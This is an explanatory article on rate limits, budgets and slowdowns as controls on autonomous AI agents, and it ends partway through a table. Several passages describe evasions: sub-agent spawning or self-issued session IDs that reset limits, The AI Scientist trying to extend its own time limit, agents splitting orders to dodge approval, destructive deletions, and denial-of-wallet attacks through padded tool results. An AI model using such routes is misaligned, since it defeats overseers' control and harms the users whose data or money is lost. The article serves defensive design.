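# Rate limits and escalation-triggered slowdowns as safety controls on autonomous AI agents

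## Why the speed of an agent matters for safety

A rate limit caps the number of actions an autonomous AI agent may take in a given time. An escalation-triggered slowdown delays or pauses an agent when its actions become more frequent, have wider effects or carry more risk. Both ideas are older than AI agents. Computer networks and cloud services have long capped the traffic they accept, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply. Developers now use these controls to make agents safer because an agent can take many actions before a person notices that something has gone wrong.

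### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human review of each step. The model only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as run a command or send a message. The software around the model, called the runtime, carries out these requests.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. The runtime executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, and control returns to the user only when a reply contains no tool call. Bolin notes that one such turn,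 from request to final answer, can include hundreds of tool calls.

The cycle can run from the first request to the last message without a person. The runtime takes part in every step, so it is the natural place to count, delay or refuse actions. However, the sandbox in Codex (a restricted environment that confines what a command can touch) covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions. A runtime can count the calls to such a tool but can't control what each call triggers on the outside server.

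Developers can require a person to approve each of an agent's actions, and Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, does this by default. Many users switch it off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they still watch but step in only when something needs correcting. These figures cover one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software work. Still, people who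 supervise an agent this way have to notice a problem before they can step in, and a faster agent does more before they notice.

As an agent's chains of actions grow longer, it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical, in some cases because decisions happen too quickly. Even where people formally keep full control, the volume of agent activity leads to fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review misses many of the errors AI systems make and that testers cannot list every possible sequence of actions beforehand,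 so someone has to judge the agent's conduct while it runs.

### Four failures that slowing can contain

In a runaway loop, an agent keeps repeating or extending its actions without making progress. For example, a maintenance agent might restart a crashed service, find the alarm still on, and keep restarting the service all night. Any one of those restarts would be reasonable. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, includes a control that cuts the agent off and hands the incident to a human after repeated failed repairs of the same object, or when a change does not improve the signal that prompted it. The harm from each pass may be no more than the cost of running the model, though "denial-of-wallet" attackers drive up that cost on purpose.

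In a cascading failure, a fault in one part of a system overloads or misleads other parts until they fail too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives an invented example from a manufacturer's supply chain. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent places rush orders for ten times the material the company needs. Other agents rearrange the factory and book lorries to match. Agents typically accept another agent's figure without the sanity check a person might make, and when the handovers happen within moments of each other, no manager has a chance to question the number.

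A single agent acting on one wrong idea can quickly do irreversible damage. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project at that speed, or about 470 files a second. The claim rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it remains an allegation. Irreversible actions are those nobody can undo, such as making a payment, sending a message or deleting files without a backup. They are uncommon. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of outside customers' tool calls and put the irreversible share at 0.8%. At that rate, a million calls would still include about 8,000 irreversible actions.

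In an escalation between automated systems, unlike in a cascade, each side reacts to the other, so each reaction prompts another. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with an inventory agent, whose target is full shelves, and a cash-flow agent, whose target is little money tied up in stock. The inventory agent orders more, the cash-flow agent delays the orders, and the inventory agent marks all of them "critical". When the cash-flow agent then demands the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. Neither agent has malfunctioned by its own measure. Some trading crashes have had a similar structure, with programs selling in response to one another's sales. The retailer's case also shows why it can help to track the number of actions as well as their value, since splitting orders evades a threshold on value but increases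 the number of orders.

### The harm arithmetic

A simple product gives the damage an agent does before anyone stops it:

**harm before the stop = actions per unit of time × time to notice and respond × harm per action**

If an agent starts deleting the wrong files at 2 per second and someone stops it after 10 minutes, 1,200 files are gone. If the same agent is limited to 6 deletions per minute, the loss is 60 files. The limit cuts the loss to a twentieth by cutting the rate by the same proportion, though it doesn't prevent any of those 60 deletions or help anyone notice the problem sooner.

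OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, argues for rate limits in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which covers damaging actions by AI systems that have too much functionality, permission or autonomy. This risk ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The guidance lists rate limiting among measures that will not prevent such actions but can limit the damage. Rate limits reduce the number of damaging actions possible in a given period and give monitoring a better chance of catching them before the damage becomes significant.

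What counts as a safe rate also depends on who is watching. An agent that deletes 60 files in ten minutes would delete 2,880 if left alone for an eight-hour night. The combined rate of all the agents matters too. If an agent starts twenty sub-agents and each may delete 6 files a minute, together they can delete 2 a second, which defeats the purpose of the limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends platform-wide limits on the number of sub-agents running at once and on their calls to outside services.

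Assuming a constant rate is a simplification. If a group of agents takes one action in the first minute and doubles its rate every minute after that, it will have taken 1,023 actions by the end of the tenth minute, compared with 10 at a steady rate of one a minute. It will take another 1,024 in the eleventh minute, so a one-minute delay in noticing allows more actions than all the previous minutes combined.

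Slowing an agent can also delay the discovery of a problem. If a monitor raises an alarm at the hundredth deletion, an agent deleting 2 files a second triggers it after 50 seconds, while one deleting 6 a minute triggers it after nearly 17 minutes. Both have deleted 100 files by then, so the limit reduces the damage only after the alarm. If a person then takes five minutes to respond, the fast agent deletes another 600 files and the slow one another 30.

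### Where the arithmetic fails

Some actions do all their damage at once, so a cap on an agent's speed cannot prevent it. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a supplier of software to car rental firms, in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider. A limit of one action an hour would have let that call through. The company's founder blamed the model less than the surrounding systems, including an interface that accepted such deletions without asking for confirmation. A confirmation step could have stopped the deletion.

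Stopping the agent afterwards does not help either, because the harm is already done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work effectively when agents take consequential and irreversible actions. For security work that must run faster than people can respond, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person set an "action envelope" in advance. The envelope can include only actions that the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. All other actions require approval or remain unavailable to the agent. On this view, speed limits suit the actions inside the envelope, where each error is tolerable but many errors together are dangerous.

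The other gap is slow harm that nobody notices. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical fraud-detection system of five agents, all variants of one base model, which share a blind spot for a new kind of fraud. Because the five agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate, and the fraud continues until human auditors find the pattern. Without an alarm to stop the harm, time, the second factor in the product, has no upper bound, so harm grows without limit at any rate above zero. A rate limit allows more time for detection, which helps only if something is monitoring for the harm.

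### Four controls

A constant rate limit acts on the first factor of the product. It allows the same number of actions each minute whatever the agent is doing, though some designs, such as the token bucket, also allow a short burst. It is predictable and doesn't require judging whether behaviour is good or bad. Its weakness is that it doesn't cap the total, so an agent limited to 6 actions a minute can still take 8,640 a day.

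A total budget caps the number of actions an agent can take, or the tokens or money it can use, in a task or session, regardless of its speed. A budget of 200 deletions limits the loss to 200 deletions, even if nobody ever checks on the agent. This makes a budget the best of the four controls against harm that goes unnoticed, as long as it does not reset with each new session. However, a long, legitimate task will also reach the limit. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* combines budgets for tool calls, model tokens and spending with a cap on changes per time window.

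A cool-down is a period after a failure or an alarm in which the runtime refuses or delays further actions. It works well against the runaway loop. If the maintenance agent has to wait five minutes after each failed restart, it can make at most about a hundred attempts in an eight-hour night. But a cool-down that only failures trigger does not slow the deletion of the wrong files, because every deletion succeeds.

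An escalation-triggered slowdown restricts an agent only when a measurement of its behaviour rises too far or too fast. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes such a scheme for markets with many interacting agents. The trigger could be a rapid increase in transactions between agents or an unusual attempt by one group to acquire resources. The response starts locally, with higher transaction costs or a rate limit on particular fast-moving agents, and can escalate to a pause of all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The main advantage over a tight constant limit is that ordinary work can run at full speed. But the trigger would miss an agent that does harm at a steady pace from the start, because the measurement would never rise.

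Permissions determine which actions an agent may take. A rate limit spreads those actions over time, a budget caps their total, a cool-down suspends them after a failure or an alarm, and an escalation-triggered slowdown tightens the allowance as the agent's behaviour changes. A kill switch ends the run outright, usually on a person's command, while a rate limit lets work continue, a cool-down or slowdown lets it resume, and a budget sets its end point in advance. The difference matters when a shutdown is incomplete. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the platform's ceilings restrict sub-agents that keep running after the agent directing them has stopped.

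## Counting actions and capping their rate

Two systems with the same limit of 60 actions a minute can allow very different amounts of damage, depending on when the minute starts, what counts as an action, and whether ten agents share the 60 or get 60 each.

### Windows and leaky buckets

The simplest method is the fixed window. The runtime keeps a single count of actions, refuses any past 60, and resets the count to zero at the start of each clock minute. However, an agent can take 60 actions in the last second before 12:01 and 60 more in the first second after it, for a total of 120 in two seconds, without exceeding the limit in either minute. This can happen without any attempt to evade the limit if the agent starts a large batch of work just before the minute changes.

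A period of length T can overlap at most ⌈T/W⌉ + 1 fixed windows of length W, where the brackets mean rounding up. A limit of N actions per window therefore allows up to N × (⌈T/W⌉ + 1) actions in that period, or 2N if the period is no longer than one window.

A sliding window removes the boundary. The runtime stores the time of every action it allows. When a new request arrives, it discards the times that are more than 60 seconds old and allows the action only if fewer than 60 remain, so no 60-second period can contain more than 60 actions. Storing the times takes memory, and a service that allows each of 100,000 users 10,000 actions a minute may have to store a billion of them.

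Many services use an approximation that keeps only two counters, one for the current clock minute and one for the previous minute. The runtime treats the previous minute's actions as evenly spread, so 15 seconds into a minute it adds three quarters of the previous count to the current one. This estimate can be too low when actions bunch together. If the agent took all 60 actions in the last second of the previous minute, the estimate is 45 and the runtime allows 15 more, although the true total for the last 60 seconds is already 60. The number of extra actions allowed grows by only about one a second, though, so the double burst can't happen.

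Two different algorithms are called "leaky bucket". In one, the bucket is a queue from which the runtime releases requests at a fixed rate. If an agent requests 30 deletions at once and the runtime releases 6 a minute, the last one waits nearly five minutes. This gives the smoothest output, but a deletion that made sense when the model requested it may be wrong by the time it runs. In the other version, the bucket is a meter. Each action raises the level, the level falls at a constant rate, and the runtime refuses any action that would make the bucket overflow. This version gives the same results as the token bucket, in which each action removes tokens and the runtime adds them back at a constant rate.

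### The token bucket and its guarantee

A token bucket holds permits for actions, called tokens. (These are unrelated to the text tokens that a language model reads and writes.) The runtime adds tokens at a rate r until the bucket reaches its capacity, b. Each action uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the runtime refuses or delays the next action. The capacity b is the burst allowance, the number of actions the agent can take at once after a period of inactivity.

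The method comes with a guarantee that takes two steps to derive. At the start of any period of length T, the bucket holds at most b tokens, because it has no room for more. During the period, the runtime adds at most rT tokens. Every action uses up a token, so the agent cannot take more actions than there were tokens:

**actions in any time T ≤ b + rT**

An agent can reach this maximum, give or take a fraction of a token, by starting with a full bucket and using each new token as soon as it arrives.

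With a burst allowance of 10 deletions and a rate of 6 a minute, an agent can delete at most 10 + 6 = 16 files in any one minute, 70 in any ten minutes, and 2,890 in an eight-hour night. The burst allowance accounts for most of the one-minute limit but little of the overnight total. If the agent tries to delete 2 files a second, it runs at full speed for about five seconds until the allowance runs out, then slows to one deletion every ten seconds.

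A developer can also start from the damage an organisation can tolerate and use the formula to calculate the limits. Suppose the people on call respond within ten minutes and could restore at most 40 files by hand. Then b + 10r must not exceed 40. If the burst allowance b is 10, the rate r can be at most 3 a minute, and if b is 30, r can be at most 1 a minute.

The table compares the methods for a nominal limit of 60 actions a minute, with a burst allowance of 10 for the token bucket.

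| Method | Most actions in 2 seconds | Most actions in any 60 seconds | What the runtime stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | One counter |
| Sliding window | 60 | 60 | Up to 60 timestamps |
| Leaky bucket as a queue | About 2 | About 60 | The waiting requests |
| Token bucket | 12 | 70 | A token count and a timestamp |

The sliding window has the tighter limit over a full minute, but an agent can use its whole allowance in the first second. The token bucket lets a developer set the burst size and the steady rate separately. This suits agents because they often make several harmless calls quickly, then pause while the model generates text. Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a tutorial chapter for agent developers, offers a token bucket for uneven workloads and a simple hard cap on the number of tool calls.

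### What to count

Tool calls are the easiest thing to count but a poor measure of harm. The call that deleted PocketOS's database would have counted the same as a call that reads a file.

Even for limiting resource use, counting calls is not enough, because any single measure misses some kind of overuse. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, added limits on requests, tokens of text and open connections to Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains why all three are needed. An agent that keeps retrying a failed call makes many requests. A task that needs a lot of reasoning may make few requests but use many tokens. A long research session can hold a connection open while sending almost no data.

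To limit harm, it makes more sense to count what an action affects. A limit on records touched treats one command that deletes 5,000 customer records as 5,000 deletions. The runtime needs that number before the command runs, so it may have to query the database for the number of matching records. A limit on money adds up the value of payments. A limit on distinct targets counts 50 emails to one colleague as one target and emails to 50 strangers as 50. When several kinds of limit are used together, one can catch what another misses. For example, a running total of payments would catch the split orders in Reid and colleagues' hypothetical retailer example.

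A token bucket can cover different kinds of actions by requiring a different number of tokens for each. If reading a file uses no tokens, editing one uses 1 and deleting one uses 5, an agent with 10 tokens can make ten edits or two deletions. The limit b + rT still holds, but it now applies to the total tokens used instead of the number of actions. An action that needs more than b tokens can never run, which is a simple way to block very large ones.

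Irreversible actions deserve their own tight limit. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, so an agent that makes 500 calls would take about four such actions. A limit of a few irreversible actions an hour would rarely delay that agent, whereas a limit on all calls strict enough to give the same protection would stop it from working. The difficulty is telling which actions are irreversible. A runtime can identify a payment tool by its name, but a shell command may delete a temporary file or the only copy of a database.

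The effect of a cap also depends on whether it counts actions when they are requested or when they are completed. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from AWS's announcement of Dogwood, a language for writing rules about an agent's past and present tool calls. An agent with a $5,000 cap requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three pass and $6,000 leaves the account. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead. The total then goes from $2,000 to $4,000 to $6,000, and the policy engine denies the third transfer. This situation is not rare, because agents often make several calls in parallel. The drawback of counting requests is that a transfer that later fails still uses up part of the cap.

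### Whose actions to count together

A rate limit on a tool protects the service behind it from overload, whoever is calling. A limit on a session or an agent contains one piece of work that has gone wrong. A limit on a user covers all the agents that person has started. A limit on all of an organisation's agents contains a fault that affects them all at once, such as a bad update to their shared instructions.

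If a rate limit applies to each agent separately, an agent can raise the total number of actions allowed by starting sub-agents. Suppose each agent has its own token bucket with a burst allowance of 10 deletions and a rate of 6 a minute, which allows up to 70 deletions in ten minutes. If one agent starts ten sub-agents, they can delete 700 files between them, and the parent can delete another 70. If each sub-agent starts ten more, those 100 agents can delete another 7,000.

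Capping the number of sub-agents that run at once does not fully solve this, because each new sub-agent usually starts with a full bucket. An agent could start one sub-agent, let it use its burst of 10 deletions, end it and start another. Starting one every five seconds would allow 120 deletions a minute, twenty times the configured rate, with only one sub-agent running at a time.

The remedy is to have an agent and all its sub-agents draw on one bucket, which keeps the total limit at 70 files in ten minutes however many sub-agents there are. One busy sub-agent can still use up all the tokens and leave the others idle, so it helps to give each agent a smaller limit within the shared one. Attackers can get round a per-user limit by spreading work over several accounts, much as sub-agents get round a per-agent limit.

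Default settings can also multiply a limit. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* gives an example in which any target (a tool or service) without its own limit gets a default of 10 requests a second. The default applies to each target separately, so four such targets can together receive 40 requests a second. This is reasonable for protecting each target from overload, but it is a poor way to cap an agent's total actions.

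### Where to keep the count

A developer can write "make no more than six deletions a minute" into an agent's instructions. The model may follow that, but nothing stops it from making a seventh. A counter in the agent's own program is a stronger control than an instruction, but many agents can edit files and run commands, so they may be able to change the limit or reset the counter, either directly or by restarting the program.

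In 2024, The AI Scientist, an agent for machine-learning research, tried to extend its own time limit, according to its developers. It used far weaker models than those of 2026, but the attempt didn't require great skill because the limit was in code that the agent could edit. An action counter in the same code would have been just as exposed.

The count must therefore be stored where the agent cannot write to it, and every action it covers must pass through the program that keeps the count. In AgentCore, that program is a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS, the rules run in the gateway, outside the agent's own code, and the agent does not see them. Hiding the rules is useful, but preventing the agent from changing them is more important, since an agent can learn a good deal about a limit from the requests that fail.

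AgentCore keeps the history for Dogwood's rules separately for each session, and the caller supplies the session identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* points out that a new session starts a new count. If the agent's own code can generate identifiers, it can therefore reset the count even when the stored number is protected from tampering. A trusted component outside the agent should issue the identifiers.

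The records behind the count also need protection. According to InfoQ, anyone who runs Dogwood themselves needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage for the history. If any of these is missing, the sum can be wrong. For example, a false timestamp can move an action out of the window, and a history kept only in memory is lost when the server restarts.

### How GitHub limits agents in code repositories

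GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents automatically in a code repository, such as when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request). GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes several limits that work together, most of them aimed at agents that trigger more agents.

The agent can only read. To create an issue, post a comment or start another workflow, it has to go through a separate component that checks, records and limits these outputs. By default, a run may assign work to one other agent and start one other workflow. GitHub explains the caps with a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. After three generations, that makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 agents. With a cap of 1, there would be three, one per generation. The cap does not end the chain, because each agent can still hand work to another.

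Other controls guard against loops. An issue or comment that a workflow creates through this component does not trigger further workflows, so an agent that responds to new issues by opening issues cannot keep triggering itself. Each AI engine, the product that supplies the agent, can run only one agent job at a time. The agent's part of a job ends after 20 minutes unless the developer changes the limit, and the developer can also set a time after which the workflow stops running agents.

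GitHub also enforces a 10-second delay between agent assignments and a 5-second delay between workflow starts, neither of which developers can turn off. These delays work like a leaky bucket with a queue. The default cap is 1, so they matter only when a developer raises it. Assigning five agents then takes about 40 seconds, which prevents a burst but gives a person little time to step in. For sensitive outputs, developers can require a person's approval instead.

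A developer can limit how many runs each user may trigger, say to five an hour, and the system cancels any run beyond that. By default, the limit exempts everyone with permission to write to the repository, so it protects against strangers who trigger the agent repeatedly but not against a script running under a maintainer's account. To cover everyone, the developer has to set the list of exempt roles to empty.

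### How Amazon limits agents at the gateway

AgentCore uses the gateway's rate limits to control speed and, separately, Dogwood's rules to control what an agent does over a session.

AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes rate limits that developers set for groups of requests, such as those from the same caller, to the same tool, or both. The gateway lets a request through only if it passes every limit that applies, so a developer can set a small limit for each tool within a larger one for each user. A rate of zero blocks a group, and changes take effect within 30 seconds, so an operator can use the same setting to cut off a misbehaving caller. AWS's *RateConfig* specifies that rates apply per second or per minute.

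If the rate-limiting service is down, or the gateway cannot tell which group a request belongs to, the request goes through, which engineers call failing open. This makes sense for managing traffic, because an outage of the limiter should not stop every customer's work. It is wrong for a safety control, because it removes the limit when the system is already faulty. AWS advises customers not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary.

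Dogwood extends Cedar, an AWS language for permission rules. A Cedar rule applies to one request at a time, so it can forbid a payment above $1,000 but not the sixth payment in an hour. A Dogwood rule can also use the session's history. It can require that a certain event happened earlier, count how often something happened within a time window, count how many different values appeared, or add up amounts. One of AWS's examples lets an agent sell shares only if, within the past hour, someone approved a sale of the same number of the same shares. A rule that counts events within a window is a rate limit, and the window can be up to 24 hours long.

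These rules start from refusal. The gateway allows a request only if a rule permits it and no rule forbids it, and where history-based rules are in force, a request without a session identifier fails. This is safer than failing open, but the rules have other gaps, which AWS documents:

- The count covers one session only. If a customer wants an agent to send at most 20 messages a day for each user, someone has to make sure that the user's agent cannot simply open another session.
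- Adding or changing a history-based rule ends all active sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. An operator who tightens a limit in the middle of an incident also wipes the count that the agent had run up.
- A rule about an action includes the current request in its count. A developer who overlooks this will set the limit one too low or too high.
- The rules do not cover requests between a gateway and agents in a different AWS account or region.

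According to InfoQ, checking a request against past actions can take longer as the history grows, and customers lose the automated reasoning tools that can analyse ordinary Cedar rules. AWS has released Dogwood's code for anyone to use, but describes its interpreter as a tool for testing the language, not for production. Live systems use AgentCore's own version.

Amazon's and GitHub's documents explain in detail how their controls work but include no figures on how often the controls stop a runaway agent or interrupt legitimate work.

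### How common limits are

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched public code for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Of 4,535 candidate repositories, collected up to the end of March 2026, 3,830 contained source code they could scan. They looked for patterns that suggest one of four safeguards: limits on tokens or context, rate, the number of turns or tool calls, and spending. They found at least one in only 71 of the scanned repositories, or 1.9%. Of these, 67 had one kind of safeguard, four had two or three, and none had all four.

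The researchers checked 40 clear-cut results by hand, half with a safeguard and half without, and found that the scan had classified all of them correctly. They also checked 80 repositories with no recorded safeguard and found three with general controls on pace or rate. They decided these did not count, so the 1.9% leaves out some ordinary rate limiting. More importantly, the scan covers the software that provides tools and carries messages to them, so it would miss a limit in the agent's runtime or in a gateway such as Amazon's. The result is good evidence that a developer who connects an agent to a public tool server cannot expect the server to slow the agent down, but much weaker evidence about how many agents run without any limit.

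For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building products with agents. Each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and described the controls they had used. Only three mentioned timeouts on the agent's actions. One stopped the agent after too many iterations, while another made the agent treat a slow tool as if it had not answered. Fourteen described checks on whether the agent had done its task correctly, often by a second model. Five described ways for an agent to reflect, retry or improve its work. One IT agent, for example, checks whether an alert has cleared and tries again if it has not, which can become a runaway loop without a stopping rule.

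The figure of three out of 35 doesn't measure how many teams use timeouts, because each developer discussed only one risk and may have had controls they did not mention. All of them also worked for the same company. Their reasons for putting off safety work in general are probably more widely shared. Twenty-two cited the engineering effort, 12 a loss in the agent's performance and nine time pressure. A basic rate limit takes little work to build compared with a second model that checks the first, so effort alone doesn't explain why so few mentioned limits. Many of the developers' concerns were about wrong answers, which slowing an agent does not fix.

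The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) listed the ten main security risks for agents, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The list includes cascading failures, for which a summary by the security company Aikido recommends rate limits, along with barriers between components, circuit breakers and tests of multi-step plans before release. In a cascade, a rate limit has to slow the traffic between agents, so limiting only calls to outside tools would not be enough.

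The developer still has to choose the number. GitHub recommends starting with a low limit, watching which runs the system cancels and raising the limit where necessary. Amazon lets a Dogwood rule run in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, so a developer can test a proposed limit over a few weeks of normal use and see how often it would have stopped a legitimate task, without interrupting any work. A developer can't tell from the record whether the limit is low enough to contain a failure, because a few normal weeks may not include one. To judge that, the developer has to calculate b + rT with a realistic estimate of how long people take to respond.

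## Budgets for steps, tokens and money

The limit b + rT grows as long as an agent runs, so a rate limit cannot stop a slow loop. Suppose an agent retries a failed job once every ten minutes under a limit of 6 actions a minute. It uses only a sixtieth of its allowance but makes 144 attempts a day. A rate limit tight enough to stop this loop would also halt ordinary work. A budget of 20 attempts ends the loop after a little over three hours. With a budget of B actions alongside the rate limit, an agent can take at most the smaller of b + rT and B actions in any time T.

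A budget can count steps, tokens, money or irreversible actions, and capping one may do little to limit the others. An agent with a cap on steps can still make expensive model calls. A cap on money doesn't limit harm, since the call that deleted PocketOS's database cost almost nothing. For agents that run computer networks and IT systems, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a budget for each level of autonomy, set together with the permitted tools and required checks.

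### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets. Khan searched the issue trackers of agent projects on GitHub for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". Each project had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either offered a budget setting or already had a report of runaway spending. The search produced 167 candidates, and Khan kept 110 of them, from 21 projects. These were the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which the maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and five borderline cases.

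A second person independently labelled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, feature requests or statements by maintainers. The two labellers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means perfect agreement). However, the count of 63 comes from a different split of the entries, so the kappa is only weak evidence that the count is reliable.

Khan sorted all 110 entries, including the unconfirmed ones, into eight mechanisms:

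| Mechanism | Entries | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | The agent keeps repeating a failed step |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | Users cannot see the true spending |
| Growing context | 13 | The model's input gets longer and longer |
| Growing storage | 13 | Stored data drives up the cost |
| No budget control | 12 | The software has no working cap on total spending |
| Delegation | 11 | Several sub-agents spend from one budget at once |
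| Dropped settings | 6 | The software discards settings meant for the model provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | A file takes up far more of the input than expected |

The two raters agreed only moderately on the mechanisms (0.44), so these counts are rough. The labels were reasonably reliable only for poor cost visibility and for media.

The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, reported by one user. Another user spent $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a loop while shortening its conversation history. In a third case, the component that monitored the agent sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call. Monitoring an agent can therefore need its own budget.

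The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched specifically for them. Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found likely cases in 12, though only one person classified these. Khan found no case where someone prevented an overrun before it cost a user money. This is to be expected in a collection of complaints, since people rarely report a loop that a cap has stopped.

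### Spending alerts and hard caps

A spending alert notifies someone that an agent has passed a threshold but lets the agent continue, while a hard cap blocks further calls. If an agent spends $10 an hour and the alert goes out at midnight, the agent will have spent another $80 by the time someone reads the message at 8 a.m.

A "budget" can be either an alert or a limit that cuts off service. According to Khan, some agent frameworks only send budget alerts after the money has been spent, while AWS's "budget actions" withdraw the service when spending crosses a threshold. Developers have to check which of the two a setting provides.

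A model provider can enforce a cap on its own servers, where the agent cannot change it. Khan lists as examples OpenAI's spending limits for a whole organisation and Anthropic's for a workspace, which is a subdivision of a customer's account. These limits cannot set a separate budget for each agent in a session or add up spending across providers. One runaway agent can also use up the shared allowance and stop all the others. OpenAI also offers a hard cap on the length of a single reply, but a loop of a thousand short replies would stay within it. A provider's cap is therefore useful as an outer limit, with the runtime enforcing a smaller budget for each task.

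### Why cost grows with the square of the number of calls

Because the runtime appends every tool result to the prompt, the provider charges for the whole history again with each call. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, the first call has an input of P tokens, the second P + T and the third P + 2T. Zhang and colleagues give the total for N calls, leaving out the model's own text:

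**total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T**

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, 20 calls use 40,000 + 190,000 = 230,000 tokens. Forty calls use 80,000 + 780,000 = 860,000, nearly four times as many. Doubling the budget from 860,000 to 1.72 million tokens would allow only 17 more calls.

This growth makes a slow loop more expensive even at a constant pace. In the example, the first call has 2,000 input tokens and the fortieth has 41,000, but each counts as one call toward a limit on calls. A cap on steps limits the cost only if something also limits the length of tool results. If each result had 20,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the same 20 calls would use 3.84 million input tokens.

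Many providers cache recently processed input and charge less when it is sent again. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, caching cut costs by half with one provider and by less than 1% with another. Even with caching, the total amount of input grows with the square of the number of calls.

Another remedy is to shorten the history. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks that need earlier tool results, with each of two providers: keep every result, delete the earlier ones, or replace them with short factual summaries produced by ordinary code rather than a model. With summaries, agents completed 10 of the 12 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. With deletion, they completed only two with each. In a separate set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the two alternatives. Summaries therefore save money while still letting agents complete most tasks,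 at least when the code keeps the right facts.

### Denial-of-wallet attacks

In the denial-of-wallet attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the attacker runs up the victim's bill through a remote tool the agent already has permission to use. The tool returns a plausible answer padded with extra text and a suggestion to call it again. A document search might report 200 partial matches and suggest looking at page 2. The runtime keeps each answer in the history, so the victim pays for the padding again with every later call. The attacker needs no password and doesn't have to divert the agent from its task.

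The researchers tested six versions of the attack. The simplest returns a similar amount of padding each time. Others vary the format to avoid filters, send the agent back and forth between several tools, or begin with short answers and lengthen them later. Another prompts the model to write long replies, which often cost more per token than input. The last adapts to the agent's behaviour.

The experiment covered 243 sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Some were normal sessions, included for comparison. Amplification was a session's total input divided by the input of its first call. The highest figure was 14,293, in a session with Mistral Large.

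That number overstates the problem because each session started from a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, and a small first call makes the ratio large. In the worked example, 40 calls give an amplification of 430. If the first prompt had 50 tokens instead of 2,000, the total would fall to 782,000 tokens but the amplification would rise to 15,640. Normal sessions also reached amplifications of up to 209.

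The cost in dollars is easier to interpret. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, and 51 of the 69 attack sessions with a known price cost more than $0.10. None of the nine normal sessions cost more than $0.025. One $3.40 session is a minor loss, but a thousand would cost a company $3,400. If the company has set a budget, the attack can use it up before the agent finishes its real task.

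Session length strongly affected amplification. On Llama 3.3, the simplest attack ended within two turns in all nine runs and averaged an amplification of about 23, while the version that began with short answers averaged 386. Results also varied widely between repeated runs, so a developer cannot rely on the model to stop in time. All six model families are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may detect the padding sooner, or they may continue longer on a task that seems unfinished.

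### Four limits in the runtime

Few public tool servers have limits of their own, so Zhang and colleagues put theirs in the runtime. The runtime checks them before it sends a tool result back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The moderate ones were:

| What the limit covers | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
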